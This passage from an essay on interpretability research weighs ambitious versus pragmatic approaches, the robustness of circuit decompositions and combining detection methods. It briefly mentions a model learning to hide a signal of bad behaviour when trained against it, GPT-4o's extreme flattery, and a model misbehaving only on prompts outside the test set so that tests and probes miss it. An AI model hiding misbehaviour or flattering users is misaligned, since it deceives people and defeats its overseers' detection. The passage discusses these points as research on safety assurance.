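Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there has to be one correct decomposition. They think neural networks may allow a range of equally good ones, and that a decomposition's faithfulness to how the model computes probably matters more than its uniqueness. If they are right, two different circuits could both be accurate, much as two maps can use different coordinates. Someone tracing a computation could then accept either circuit, provided that it correctly predicted the effects of interventions.

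The present decomposition is only partly faithful. Removing supposedly irrelevant pieces changed the model's output moderately when an adversary had 20 steps to choose them, and drastically when it had 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, or even desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would never matter in normal use. They suggest asking which pieces researchers would realistically want to remove, and on which inputs. Their suggestion is close to the pragmatic view, even though the method serves an ambitious goal.

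Robustness also matters for claims that a mechanism is absent. An attribution graph explains one prompt, so even a perfect graph can't show that a mechanism plays no part on other prompts. One commenter on Gao's post asked what would follow if every small set of inputs had an explanation but no single explanation covered all inputs. If researchers can remove irrelevant pieces in any combination, they can merge the explanations of two inputs and expect the result to work for both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build a global explanation this way, but don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough.

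### The pragmatic reply

Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that full understanding is unattainable because models contain more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a perfect answer requires ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make it wrong. Researchers could settle for strong but imperfect evidence, but the commenter saw little reason to call that ambitious rather than pragmatic. Even that kind of evidence is hard to get, partly because when researchers remove one component of a model, another can compensate.

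The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue alongside other work, since it may produce new tools and apply to very different future models. A third commenter argued for continuing because developers who use a simple signal of bad behaviour to improve a model may teach it to hide the signal. Deeper understanding could let them correct the cause instead, and might be harder for a model to evade.

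If complete understanding is out of reach, several partial methods might together provide enough assurance. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, comes close to this position. To judge a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large, diverse teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, supported by analyses of its activations. Potts notes that OpenAI found and fixed extreme flattery in GPT-4o without any known help from studies of its internal mechanisms. But Potts expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise, and would invest in interpretability for that reason.

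Combining different methods reduces missed detections in the same way as combining several SAEs. If three methods each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, independently of one another, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. An SAE can help without being canonical, as long as it catches some of the cases the other methods miss.

Different methods are more likely to fail independently than SAEs trained with different seeds, because they use different evidence. But they can still fail together. If a model behaves badly only on prompts outside the test set, it will pass a behavioural test, and a probe or an SAE applied to the same test prompts may also find nothing if the mechanism behind the bad behaviour is inactive on them.
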